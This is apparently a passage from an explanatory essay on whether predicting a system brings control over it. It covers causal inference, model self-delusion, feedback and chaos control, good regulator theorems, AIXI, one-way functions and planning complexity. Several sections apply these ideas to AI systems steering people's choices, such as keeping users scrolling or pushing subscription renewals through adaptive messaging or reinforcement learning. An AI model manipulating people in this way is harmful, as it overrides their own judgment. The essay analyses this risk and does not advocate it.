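The adjustment depends on a *causal graph*, a diagram of which things influence which. If the doctors were also responding to an unrecorded sign of resistance, the same calculation could give a wrong answer, and nothing in the data would reveal the error. Bareinboim (2025) describes causal inference as an engine that takes a question, data and assumptions, and returns whether the question can be answered from them. Two analysts with the same data but different assumptions may therefore disagree about whether a question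 can be answered.

A *natural experiment* relies instead on knowing that chance or an arbitrary rule decided who got what. Dutta (2026), in *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education*, discusses this in the context of universities trying to prevent dropout. Universities can predict dropout usefully, but Dutta points out that the best predictors, such as earlier grades, are often things they can't change.

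Purdue University found that students who took courses that used its Course Signals system, which showed them a red, yellow or green light, were more likely to stay enrolled. Critics replied that students who stay longer have time to take more of these courses, so the correlation would appear even if the lights did nothing. Dutta sees a better opportunity to test an intervention at Georgia State University, which gives small grants to students with modest unpaid bills, using a threshold to decide who gets one. Students just on either side of the threshold are probably alike in other respects, so a jump in the graduation rate at the threshold would be good evidence that the grant works, at least for students near it.

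### When a forecaster starts to act

A language model first learns by watching, as its developers train it to predict the next word in text people have written. A chatbot then uses those predictions to choose its own words. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shaking the foundations* that this step from predicting to acting can go wrong even if the predictions are perfect.

In a simple example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew. The opened box contains the prize in every record, so the model correctly predicts that any box the expert opens will contain the prize.

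Now the model must choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice like the expert's, it will assign probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, though the real probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. The expert's knowledge is a confounder, because it determined both which box the expert opened and what the expert found there.

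The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. Seeing the expert open box 1 is evidence about where the prize is, but the model's own choice to open it, written do(open box 1), is not. A model that follows this rule still learns from the results of its actions, but not from having chosen them.

Ortega and colleagues simulated a game played over several rounds with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert in the records plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose a model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should cut the odds that machine 3 is the best to a third of what they were. But if the model also treats its own choice as evidence, as if the expert had made it, the choice multiplies the odds by six, so they double overall. The probability it assigns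 to machine 3 being the best rises from 20 to 33 per cent, when it should have fallen to about 8 per cent. In three runs of this kind, the model settled on a wrong machine twice. In three runs where it treated its choices as interventions, it moved towards the best machine every time.

The same thing could happen in a sales conversation. Experienced salespeople might offer an upgrade only to customers who sound keen, and a transcript wouldn't record their tone of voice. A model trained on the transcripts would correctly predict that sales tend to follow such offers. If the model then made the offer to every customer, it could treat its own offer as evidence that the customer was keen and overestimate the chance of a sale.

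Ortega and colleagues think the error will be small when the rest of the conversation reveals the information the model needs, as a customer's own messages often do. Their evidence is a mathematical argument with toy examples, so it doesn't show how often real chatbots make this mistake.

They also describe a training method that removes the error. After the model acts, an expert who knows the hidden facts shows what they would have done instead. The training moves the model towards the expert's choice, but the interaction continues from the model's own action. The expert must be present during training. Recordings are generally not enough, because they don't show what would have happened after an action the recorded expert didn't take.

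Developers now usually train chatbots further on the chatbots' own responses, using ratings or success at tasks. This training, called reinforcement learning, is a form of doing, and Bareinboim and colleagues place it in the second layer. What a model learns depends on what the developers measure. A model trained on ratings may learn which answers raters like without learning which messages make people renew a subscription.

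Theoretical work since then has measured how much can be missing from a model learned only by watching. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) finds families of systems with n yes-or-no variables in which a short, fixed-length description is enough to answer every question about what one would see, but answering every question about interventions takes additional information that grows with the square of n. The paper connects this to benchmarks on which language models reason unevenly about causes, and concludes that in the worst case, training on observations "need not" produce competence with interventions. There are reasons to think ordinary human text doesn't resemble the worst case.

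### Other people's interventions

Human text describes many interventions and their results, including clinical trials, marketing experiments and thousands of arguments that did or didn't change someone's mind. A model trained on this text may therefore have learned about a drug from the results of a trial, not only from observations of patients who took it.

A model can learn the effects of some interventions by predicting text that reports them. The hierarchy theorem rules out deriving a drug's effect from observations of patients alone, but a sentence stating the result of a randomised trial already gives information about an intervention. A model trained on such text may learn a good deal about persuasion in general, such as whether reminders tend to increase renewals, without having sent any messages.

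The reply is weaker when it relies on records of people acting. The tank's operator intervened at every step, and the records still didn't show what the valve does. An intervention is informative when whoever made it chose it independently of the other things that affect the outcome. People rarely choose their words that way. Ortega and colleagues argue that even a dataset containing every possible sequence of actions and results would not solve the problem if hidden facts influenced the actions.

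Some records have the necessary independence. If a call centre assigns customers to whichever salesperson is free, and the salespeople have different habits, the records resemble those of the tank under two different rules. An analyst who knows how the centre assigns calls can compare the salespeople's results. Logs of randomised tests are better still, and companies that run websites have many of them.

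Anyone who can act on a system can also create such records. A magazine that wants to know whether a discount increases renewals can offer it to subscribers chosen at random. If about half of subscribers normally renew, roughly 10,000 people in each group will usually be enough to detect a difference of two percentage points. The result is an average, so a discount that leaves the total unchanged may have won over some subscribers and put off as many others. The magazine could repeat the test separately for new and long-standing subscribers, but it can never see what the same person would have done both with and without the offer.

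## Can a system be controlled without being predicted well?

People can control a system they predict badly if they can see what is happening and correct for it soon enough. Repeated measurement often makes control possible with much less knowledge of the system than a randomised test provides.

### How feedback replaces foresight

If the forecast is for a 5-degree night, a timer that runs the heater half the time should keep the room at 20 degrees. If the temperature outside drops to −5 instead, the room with the timer will drift down towards 10. A thermostat will run the heater about five minutes in every six and hold the room within about a quarter of a degree of 20.

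Feedback can also make up for a poor model of the input's effect. In the chemical tank, the next temperature error was 0.9y + 0.5u plus noise, and the operator's rule u = −0.8y halved the error at each step. If the valve's real strength is b instead of 0.5, the rule multiplies the error by 0.9 − 0.8b, so the error shrinks for any b between −0.125 and 2.375. Suppose the tank is 10 degrees too warm and b is really 1.5. An operator who believes b is 0.5 will predict that the tank will next be 5 degrees too warm, but it will really be 3 degrees too cold. The prediction is off by 8 degrees, but the tank still ends up closer to its target than the operator expected.

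The operator still has to know which way the valve works. If b is −0.5, the same rule makes the error grow by 30 per cent at every step. Feedback compensates for mistakes about the size of an effect much better than for mistakes about its direction, so it still requires causal knowledge.

Feedback also has to be quick. The rule u = −1.8y cancels the whole error in one step if the reading is fresh. Suppose each reading is two steps old, and the tank has been one degree too warm for a while when the operator starts using the rule. The operator goes on cooling after the tank has reached its target, because the old readings still show it too warm. Three steps after the operator starts, the tank is 1.7 degrees too cold. Five steps after that, it is 2.6 degrees too warm, and the swings keep growing. In his lecture *Feedback Fundamentals*, Åström (2020) lists making "good systems from bad components"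 among the benefits of feedback, and instability among its dangers.

A controller that only reacts to errors must also let some error happen first. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, give the example of a cow. A centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after its blood has cooled. The cow's skin senses cold air earlier, so its nervous system can usually respond before its blood temperature falls. Conant and Ashby consider this simple kind of foresight better than waiting for the error.

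This matters for steering people because some would-be persuaders get much faster feedback than others. A magazine whose subscribers renew once a year learns about each subscriber's decision too late to change it. A chatbot gets a reply after every message, so it might steer someone it initially understood poorly. Experimenters have steered people's choices by adapting to each response.

### Systems that look alike until someone controls them

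Feedback can make up for a bad model. A model that forecasts better also isn't always more useful for control, as Åström and Murray (2008) show with two pairs of systems in *Robust Performance*, a chapter of their textbook *Feedback Systems*.

The first pair is 100/(s + 1) and 100/(s − 1). These expressions, called *transfer functions*, are shorthand for equations that describe how an output y responds to an input u:

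100/(s + 1) means dy/dt = −y + 100u

100/(s − 1) means dy/dt = y + 100u

Here dy/dt is the rate at which y changes. With no input, the system with −y returns to zero, and the system with +y moves away from zero at a growing rate. If both start at 0.01, after 10 units of time the stable system is practically at zero and the unstable one is at about 220, so anyone who mistook one for the other would make very inaccurate forecasts.

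Now apply *unit feedback*, which means setting u to the target minus y. The equations become

dy/dt = −101y + 100 × target

dy/dt = −99y + 100 × target

The stable system settles at 99 per cent of the target and the runaway system at 101 per cent. Both get most of the way there in about 0.03 units of time. The feedback is so strong that the result is almost the same whether the system would return to zero or run away when left alone.

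The other pair is 100/(s + 1) again and 100/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²). The extra factors represent two short lags, such as a slightly slow valve followed by a slightly slow pipe. If the input steps from 0 to 1 and stays there, both outputs climb towards 100 and never differ by more than about 4.5. *When are two systems similar?*, a JuliaControl software tutorial that reworks the example, adds noise to the data from such a test and finds that it would be very hard to tell which model fits better.

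Yet unit feedback makes the lagged system unstable. Its output oscillates around the target about seven times per unit of time, and each cycle is nearly a quarter larger than the one before. Like the stale readings in the tank, the lags delay the effect of each correction, so the controller has already overcorrected by the time the output responds.

The usual fix is to make the controller react less strongly. The lagged system is stable if the controller multiplies the error by less than about 0.84, and JuliaControl gets a smooth response with 0.2. So an engineer who didn't know about the lags could still control the system by using a small multiplier, though the output would settle a bit further from the target.

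The *Vinnicombe metric* measures how differently two systems behave under feedback, from 0 (identical) to 1. The stable and runaway systems are 0.02 apart. For the stable and lagged systems, Åström and Murray give 0.98 and JuliaControl calculates 0.89. Both figures are far above one third, the maximum Vinnicombe recommended for a reasonably robust design.

Many systems can be controlled with a model that is fairly accurate only about changes at around one rate, roughly the rate at which feedback becomes too weak to correct them. Åström and Murray work this out for a car's cruise control. At the rate where the system is most sensitive to error, the model can be wrong by up to 87 per cent of the response it predicts without making the car's speed unstable. For much faster changes, the error can be up to five times the predicted response. Ordinary measures of forecasting accuracy don't single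 out the errors that matter for control.

### Holding a chaotic system still

Chaotic systems are the standard examples of systems that nobody can forecast far ahead. One of the simplest is the *logistic map*, a rough model of a population that breeds and then runs short of food. If x is the population as a fraction of its maximum, the next generation is

x(next) = r × x × (1 − x)

where r is the growth rate. With r = 3.9, x jumps about without ever settling into a repeating pattern. An error of one part in a million in the starting value typically ruins a forecast within about thirty generations.

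There is one value at which x could stay, (r − 1)/r, or about 0.744. But this *fixed point* is unstable, because each generation multiplies a small deviation from it by −1.9. In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to hold a chaotic system at such a point with small, well-timed changes to a parameter such as r. Near the fixed point,

next deviation ≈ −1.9 × deviation + 0.19 × change in r

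To make the next deviation zero, the controller has to change r by about 10 times the present deviation. If x is 0.01 too high, raising r by about 0.10 for one generation nearly cancels the deviation. The next deviation is about −0.0009 rather than zero because the formula is approximate, so the next correction to r is about a tenth as large.

If x is far from 0.744, this rule would require a large change in r. The controller therefore does nothing until x comes close by itself, which eventually happens in a chaotic system. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, simulated the method with r = 3.7825, where the fixed point is about 0.7355. They switched the controller on at generation 50 and let it act only when x was between 0.725 and 0.745. It held x near the fixed point until they switched it off at generation 150, and the chaos returned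 at once.

The method does depend on prediction, but only one generation ahead. It requires knowing where the fixed point is, how fast deviations from it grow, and how much a change in r affects the next generation. The last is an interventional prediction. Someone could know all three and still be unable to predict the size of an uncontrolled population a hundred generations ahead.

The method can also hold x steady only at certain values. If r can vary only between 3.8 and 4, the controller can hold x at a value between about 0.737 and 0.75, but not at 0.3. The method needs only small adjustments because it keeps the system at a point where it could already have stayed.

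Researchers have tried similar ideas on simulated weather. Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun, for example, worked with Edward Lorenz's three-variable model of convection, whose state switches unpredictably between two regions. They kept the state in one region by repeatedly making short forecasts and adding small nudges. Controlling actual weather would be far harder, because the atmosphere has vastly more variables and nobody can measure or nudge them all.

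### How much a measurement can help

Touchette and Lloyd also proved a limit on what feedback can achieve. They measure uncertainty by *entropy*, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Controlling a system usually means reducing this uncertainty, since a controller wants the system to end up in a particular state wherever it started. Their result is

reduction with feedback ≤ best reduction without feedback + information gathered

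So each bit of information that the controller gathers about the system's present state can buy at most one extra bit of reduction.

A simple version of their example is a coin under a cup. You want it to show heads, and you can either turn it over or leave it alone. If you can't look, neither choice helps, because the coin is equally likely to show heads or tails afterwards. If you look, you gain one bit of information, and you can remove the whole bit of uncertainty by turning the coin over only when it shows tails. If you misread the coin 10 per cent of the time, you gain only about 0.53 bits, and the coin will show heads 90 per cent of the time, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

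No long-range forecast comes into this. The controller has to know how the coin is lying now and what turning it over does.

The bound also implies a minimum amount of information that a controller needs when the system itself generates uncertainty. In the logistic map with r = 3.9, deviations near the fixed point grow 1.9-fold each generation, which adds about 0.93 bits of uncertainty. To hold the population there, a controller must gather at least that much information every generation, slightly less than one yes-or-no answer can provide.

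A controller can easily waste information. If a thermometer's errors vary as much as the temperature itself, a controller that subtracts the full reading gains nothing, because it replaces the temperature's variation with an equal amount of measurement error. Subtracting half the reading halves the variance, and Touchette and Lloyd show that this is the best possible use of the information. But choosing one half requires knowing how noisy the thermometer is, so even this very simple controller works better with some kind of model, though it is partly a model of the thermometer.

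### When better forecasts don't improve control

Many controllers predict something, such as traffic or the weather, and then choose the best plan for that prediction. Zeng, Yin and Yin (2024) show in *Does Optimal Control Always Benefit from Better Prediction?* that a forecaster with a lower mean squared error, or one that assigned a higher probability to what actually happened, can lead to worse control. This can happen even when its forecasts are arbitrarily close to the best possible.

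Suppose a caretaker drains the water pipes whenever the forecast is below freezing. One forecaster always predicts 2 degrees too high, and another always predicts 5 degrees too low. On a night when the temperature falls to −1, the first predicts 1 degree, so the caretaker leaves the pipes full and they burst. The second predicts −6, so the caretaker drains them. On a night of 10 degrees, both forecasts correctly lead the caretaker to leave the pipes alone. The first forecaster has smaller errors but is worse to rely on here, because it can predict a temperature above freezing when the actual temperature is below.

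Zeng and colleagues recommend judging forecasters by the quality of the control decisions they lead to. *Decision-focused learning*, a growing area of machine learning, similarly trains a forecaster directly on the quality of the resulting decisions.

The same problem arises in *model-based reinforcement learning*, where an AI agent learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to choose actions that earn a reward. In 2020 Nathan Lambert and colleagues named it *objective mismatch*. Developers usually train the model to predict the next state, but they want the agent to earn a high reward. Lambert and colleagues found that models with better one-step predictions did not always earn more reward. An agent may need very accurate predictions in the few situations that its best plan passes through and hardly any accuracy elsewhere, whereas an average over all the data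 gives every situation the same weight.

Later researchers have tried to combine the two aims, for instance by training the model to predict a plan's reward accurately even if it gets other details wrong. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes world models in a similar way. Different models can represent different parts of the world, in more or less detail, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions.

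There is also some evidence that networks trained to predict can be surprisingly good at control. Tikhonov, Marzen and Dedeo (2022), in *How Predictive Minds Explain and Control Dynamical Systems*, studied neural networks with a form of memory as they interacted with dynamical systems. In many cases the networks were better at controlling and explaining the systems than at predicting them. The comparison depends on how each task is scored, and the systems were simple, but the result is the opposite of what one would expect if control were just prediction plus an extra difficulty.

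Forecasts can still help with control. A perfect interventional prediction would have saved the pipes and revealed the lags. But among imperfect models, one that forecasts more accurately can be less useful for control, so a benchmark of how well an AI system predicts people may overstate or understate how well it could steer them.

### Must a good controller contain a model?

Some theorists have argued that a successful controller must at least contain a model of what it controls, even if it forecasts poorly. The best-known version of this argument is the *good regulator theorem* of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. They concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate its owner's survival successfully and efficiently.

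Conant and Ashby proved a more modest claim. In their setup, a system's events and the regulator's responses jointly determine an outcome, and a regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome. They showed that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same event. They call such a regulator a model because its responses are a function of the system's events.

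The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from one response to the other, in whichever direction makes the outcomes' probabilities more unequal, would lower the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal. Every response it gives to an event must therefore lead to the same outcome, and all but one of those responses can be dropped without changing the outcome.

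A thermostat meets this definition. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which takes the theorem at face value, says that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense". But nobody could use that model to predict how warm the room will be in an hour.

Critics have also pointed out that a regulator that does the same thing whatever happens can count as a model, because the function from events to responses may be constant. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, and called these unnecessarily complex. John Wentworth says in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that their claim is "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure.

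One commenter on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* objected to measuring success by entropy. If the streets fill with rubbish whenever the regulator does nothing, doing nothing produces a perfectly reliable outcome, so it counts as good regulation under the theorem. Others replied that a "regulator" in this sense makes things regular, not good, and that one can express a goal in terms of entropy by choosing the right outcome variable. These replies answer the objection, but they don't make the model any richer.

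Wentworth's repair adds conditions under which the regulator must keep more information. Suppose the regulator receives information about the system early, can store only a summary of it, and is given one of many possible tasks only later. If every difference in what the early information could reveal about the system would change the best action in at least one task, an optimal summary has to preserve everything that information reveals about the system, and so can fairly be called a model.

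Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that whenever a regulator keeps a system within a set of good states, an observer can interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its environment that change consistently with what it senses. These attributed beliefs may be trivial, for instance that the environment is in one of the states from which the regulator's behaviour works. So the theorem doesn't imply that successful regulators can predict anything interesting.

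### Agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a stronger result in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They showed that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment. Their term *world model* means an approximation of the probability of each next state, given the present state and the agent's action. These are interventional predictions, and anyone who has them for every state and action can work out what any plan would lead to.

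Their proof extracts the predictions from the agent's choices. Imagine a lever that drops either a red or a blue ball, and an agent that has learned to use it. Before pulling the lever 100 times, the agent must either ring a bell or blow a whistle. If it rings the bell, it succeeds when at most 30 of the pulls drop a red ball. If it blows the whistle, it succeeds when more than 30 do. A competent agent will choose whichever outcome is more likely. We then offer the same choice with other numbers in place of 30. If the agent switches from the whistle to the bell at about 40, we can infer that the lever drops red about 40 per cent of the time, even though the agent never stated a prediction.

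If the agent always succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent on goals of up to n steps, the error in the estimate of a probability P is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For example, if an agent is at least 90 per cent as successful as possible on goals of up to 101 steps, one can estimate a probability whose true value is one half to within about 0.075. An agent that doesn't succeed often can give the same guarantee if its goals are long enough. One that is only 10 per cent as successful as possible would have to handle goals of 901 steps.

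The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can always see the current state, and that the probabilities never change. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other and that the agent doesn't choose randomly. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose randomly and can't see everything, and shows that a smaller range of goals is enough. Randomising makes the recovered model less accurate, but the agent must still learn about its environment.

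Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

The result does not apply to agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover even partial information about the probabilities from such an agent's choices, however well it performs. This fits the thermostat, which can do its one job without any ability to predict. Controlling one quantity may need hardly any model, but controlling many different outcomes through plans of many steps needs a good one. An AI system might be able to keep people scrolling without being able to predict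 how they respond, but it would presumably need that ability to get them to do almost anything.

Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows only that the agent's behaviour encodes the predictions, not that the agent plans with them. No human population meets the theorem's assumptions, so it is at best a guide to what wide control over people would require.

### Catching a ball

Psychologists who favour *perceptual control theory*, which William Powers developed in the mid-twentieth century, think much skilled behaviour works more like a thermostat than a planner. In their view, people and animals act to keep what they perceive close to what they want to perceive. In *Coming Full Circle*, Mansell (2023) asks whether control is more important than prediction.

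A favourite example is a fielder running to catch a high ball. One might expect the fielder to estimate the ball's speed and angle, calculate where it will land and run there. But the physicist Seville Chapman pointed out in 1968 that there is a simpler way. Ignore air resistance, and suppose the ball is coming straight towards the fielder, at horizontal speed v. To someone standing where it will land, the tangent of the ball's angle above the horizon after time t is

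gt / 2v

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This rises at a constant rate. If the fielder is too far forward, the tangent rises faster and faster, and if the fielder is too far back, its rise slows down. So the fielder can run backwards when the rise speeds up and forwards when it slows down, and will arrive at the right place without ever having worked out where it is.

The rule still depends on a fact about how balls fly, and Virgo and colleagues' theorem suggests that an observer could describe the fielder as having beliefs about the ball. But the fielder can't use the rule to predict where the ball will land, or for any task besides catching it, such as telling a teammate where to stand.

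The fielder's method also works only because the ball stays in the air for several seconds, which gives the fielder time to keep correcting. A batter facing a fast pitch has about 0.4 seconds, much of it taken up by reacting and swinging, so the batter has to predict where the ball will be.

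## If the effect of every action can be foreseen, can the right action be found?

Someone who can't make corrections along the way has to choose an action in advance by predicting what each one would do. If every prediction is correct, this is easy when there are only a few possible actions, but finding the right one can be practically impossible when there are very many.

### Trying each option in the model

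Suppose the magazine has five renewal letters, and a correct interventional model predicts that a particular subscriber has a 40, 48, 52, 55 or 61 per cent chance of renewing, depending on the letter. The magazine sends the letter with the 61 per cent chance, which is the best of the five, and doesn't need to know why it works. This is the best case for the view that prediction brings control, because the magazine only had to compare its predictions.

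*Model predictive control*, which is common in chemical plants, applies the same method to plans and keeps repeating it. Suppose the heated room is at 15 degrees, and the owner wants it to be at least 20 in an hour with as little heating as possible. If the controller can turn the heater on or off every ten minutes, there are 64 possible plans. Running each through the formula shows that the heater has to be on for 40 minutes. For example, waiting 20 minutes and then heating for 40 would bring the room to 20.4 degrees. The controller also uses feedback. It carries out only the first ten minutes of its plan, then measures the temperature and plans again. If someone has opened a window, the next plan starts from the colder temperature.

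*Planning as inference* means assuming that a plan has succeeded and working out which actions probably led to the success. If two letters have renewal rates of 90 and 40 per cent, and the calculation starts by treating them as equally likely, then after a renewal the probability that the first letter was sent is 69 per cent. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) applies this to whole *policies*, which are rules for what to do in each situation, and gives more weight to policies with a higher expected return. Planners can then use statisticians' approximate inference methods.

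*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) shows that some versions of this idea lead to bad choices when chance plays a large part. One version looks for the single most likely course of events that ends in success. Suppose the 90 per cent letter can work in three ways, each with a probability of 30 per cent, and the other letter can work in only one way, with a probability of 40 per cent. The most likely successful course of events then involves the worse letter, so this version selects that letter.

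### A universal predictor with a search attached

In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2000), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined a universal method of prediction with a search over actions, which extends prediction to action about as far as possible. He later called the result AIXI.

The prediction method comes from Ray Solomonoff. It covers every environment a computer could simulate and gives each a starting weight of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Each new observation shifts weight towards the environments in which it was more likely.

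On its own, this only produces forecasts. In *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, Hutter turns it into an agent by making the probability of each observation depend on the agent's past actions as well as on past observations. The resulting agent, AIXI, considers every course of action up to some horizon, with every series of observations that might follow, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI explores without special instruction because an action that reduces its uncertainty can raise its expected reward later.

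In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. If so, a good enough predictor needs only a goal and a search to become a very capable agent. According to Schmidhuber's *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), AIXI eventually matches the average reward of an agent that knew its environment from the start, but even in theory this holds only in classes of environments where some policy can do so. This excludes, for example, a case where the agent must choose between two unmarked doors, one of which leads to a room with no way out.

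The larger problem is that AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can run it. Hutter also designed a computable version that does at least as well as any agent limited to computing time t and size l, but it takes time on the order of t × 2ˡ. If l is only 100 bits, 2ˡ is about 10³⁰. Searching over actions also takes a lot of computation. With 4 possible actions and 10 possible observations in each round, looking ten rounds ahead means considering about 10¹⁶ sequences of actions and observations.

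### A vault that anyone can simulate

Sometimes even a perfect simulator doesn't help find the input that produces a desired output. SHA-256 is a widely used *hash function*, a fixed procedure that turns any text into a string of 256 zeros and ones. Changing one letter of the text typically changes about half of those digits. A vault could compute the SHA-256 hash of whatever phrase someone types and open if the hash matches a stored string.

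A thief with the vault's complete plans, including the stored string, can predict almost instantly how the vault will respond to any phrase. Unlike the plans of an ordinary combination lock, these don't reveal what opens it, because the vault doesn't contain the phrase. If the owner chose a long random one, the thief knows no practical method better than trying phrases until one works. That would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts, or about 4 × 10⁴⁸ years at a billion trillion attempts a second.

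Some phrase opens the vault, and the thief can predict exactly what any phrase would do, but can't search through enough phrases to find one that works. Near misses don't help, because a phrase whose hash matches the first 20 digits gives no clue to one that matches the rest. Matching only those 20 digits would be easy, taking about a million attempts, so the difficulty depends on how exact the match has to be. The thief might also find another way to open the vault, such as bribing a guard.

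A function f is *one-way* if a fast algorithm can compute f(x) from any x, but any fast algorithm given f(x) for a randomly chosen x will almost always fail to find an input that produces the same output. "Fast" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If one-way functions exist, there are systems that anyone can simulate quickly but nobody can quickly bring to a chosen output. SHA-256 has a fixed output size, so this definition doesn't strictly apply to it, and its security is a separate conjecture.

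Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast algorithm can solve, and NP is the class whose proposed solutions a fast algorithm can check. Checking whether a phrase opens the vault is easy, so if P equalled NP, finding one would be easy too, and one-way functions wouldn't exist. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, but the question is still open, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, but this doesn't settle whether P equals NP. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) discusses the result.

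A function that seems one-way can also prove easier to invert than people thought. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they didn't name the algorithms. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) had already studied a related warning from the US National Security Agency in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". These curves are the basis of calculations that are easy to do forwards and were supposed to be infeasible to reverse.

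RSA, an older system that depends on how hard it is to recover two large prime numbers from their product, is still acceptable under the warning. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) takes this as a sign that AI systems haven't made progress on factoring. None of these statements reports a weakness in hash functions. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, also remains confident in its newer standards, one of which relies entirely on hash functions. So the vault still looks safe, though nobody can prove that it is.

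### Planning problems that are hard in the worst case

Cryptographers design hash functions to be hard to invert, but planning problems that nobody designed can be hard too. In a linear system that passes Kalman's test, you can find the inputs that lead to a target by solving linear equations. Finding them can be harder in *Boolean networks*, a simple model of genes in which each gene is on or off and a logical rule sets its next value. *Control of Boolean networks* (Tatsuya Akutsu and colleagues, 2007) showed that finding inputs to take such a network from one state to another is *NP-hard*, meaning that a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The paper also gives a fast method for networks shaped like trees.

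A small example suggests why the general problem is hard. Suppose the controller can set some switches, and each gene turns on if at least one of three conditions holds, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is on, or switch 7 is off". The controller wants every gene on. Going through the rules once is enough to predict the result of any given setting. But finding a setting that turns on every gene is the problem known as *3-SAT*, which is NP-hard because the genes' conditions can conflict in complicated ways. With 300 switches, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible settings.

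Until recently, many researchers accepted the *exponential-time hypothesis*, which states that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of switches. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes OpenAI's refutation of it in October 2026, and Anthropic published its own in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). This is a major theoretical result, but it doesn't make the controller's task easier in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

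How hard it is to find the right action also depends on how much the planner can see. A planner that always sees the system's current state can work backwards, finding the best action for each state in the last round, then in the round before, and so on. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and 100 rounds, it has to evaluate only 400,000 combinations of state, action and round, even though there are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of actions.

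Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning becomes much harder when the planner sees only part of the state. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any problem in NP and probably harder. One reason is that the best action may depend on everything the planner has seen so far. With two possible observations per round, there are about a billion possible histories after 30 rounds. They also showed that even with unlimited time to prepare, a planner probably couldn't act optimally using only fast calculations along the way. Anyone trying to steer another person sees only part of that person's state.

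### Why this protects people less than it seems to

These results concern the worst case. If P and NP differ, no fast method solves all of these planning problems exactly, but one might still solve nearly all the ones that come up in practice. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that existing tools can solve or closely approximate many practical cases of NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP. Fortnow notes that P ≠ NP could be true while solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about.

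A planner may also accept a good plan instead of the best one. Someone who tries 300 plans at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one in the top 1 per cent, however many plans there are. Whether that helps depends on how good those top plans are. Practically all of them would fail to open the vault, but in a renewal campaign they might be nearly as good as the best plan.

Reinforcement learning usually does much better than random trials. An agent tries a policy in a simulator, shifts it towards whatever produced more reward, and repeats this perhaps millions of times. For tasks with 4 options in each of 100 rounds, it can find good policies after trying only a tiny fraction of the 10⁶⁰ possible sequences. Researchers have trained such an agent to steer people's choices in a simple game. The method works when similar situations call for similar actions and partial success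 is visible, because each attempt then gives information about many others. Most persuasion probably has both features. A letter that makes a subscriber slightly keener helps the agent find one that makes her keener still, whereas failed attempts on the vault give no such clues.

So the difficulty of search seems to be weak protection against steering. It protects better against someone who needs an exact and unusual response, especially if the target, like the vault's owner, has arranged for only a secret phrase to produce it.

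### Searching a flawed model finds its mistakes

The discussion so far assumes a perfect model. With an imperfect model, a more thorough search can lead to a worse action, because the action with the best forecast is often one whose value the model overestimates.

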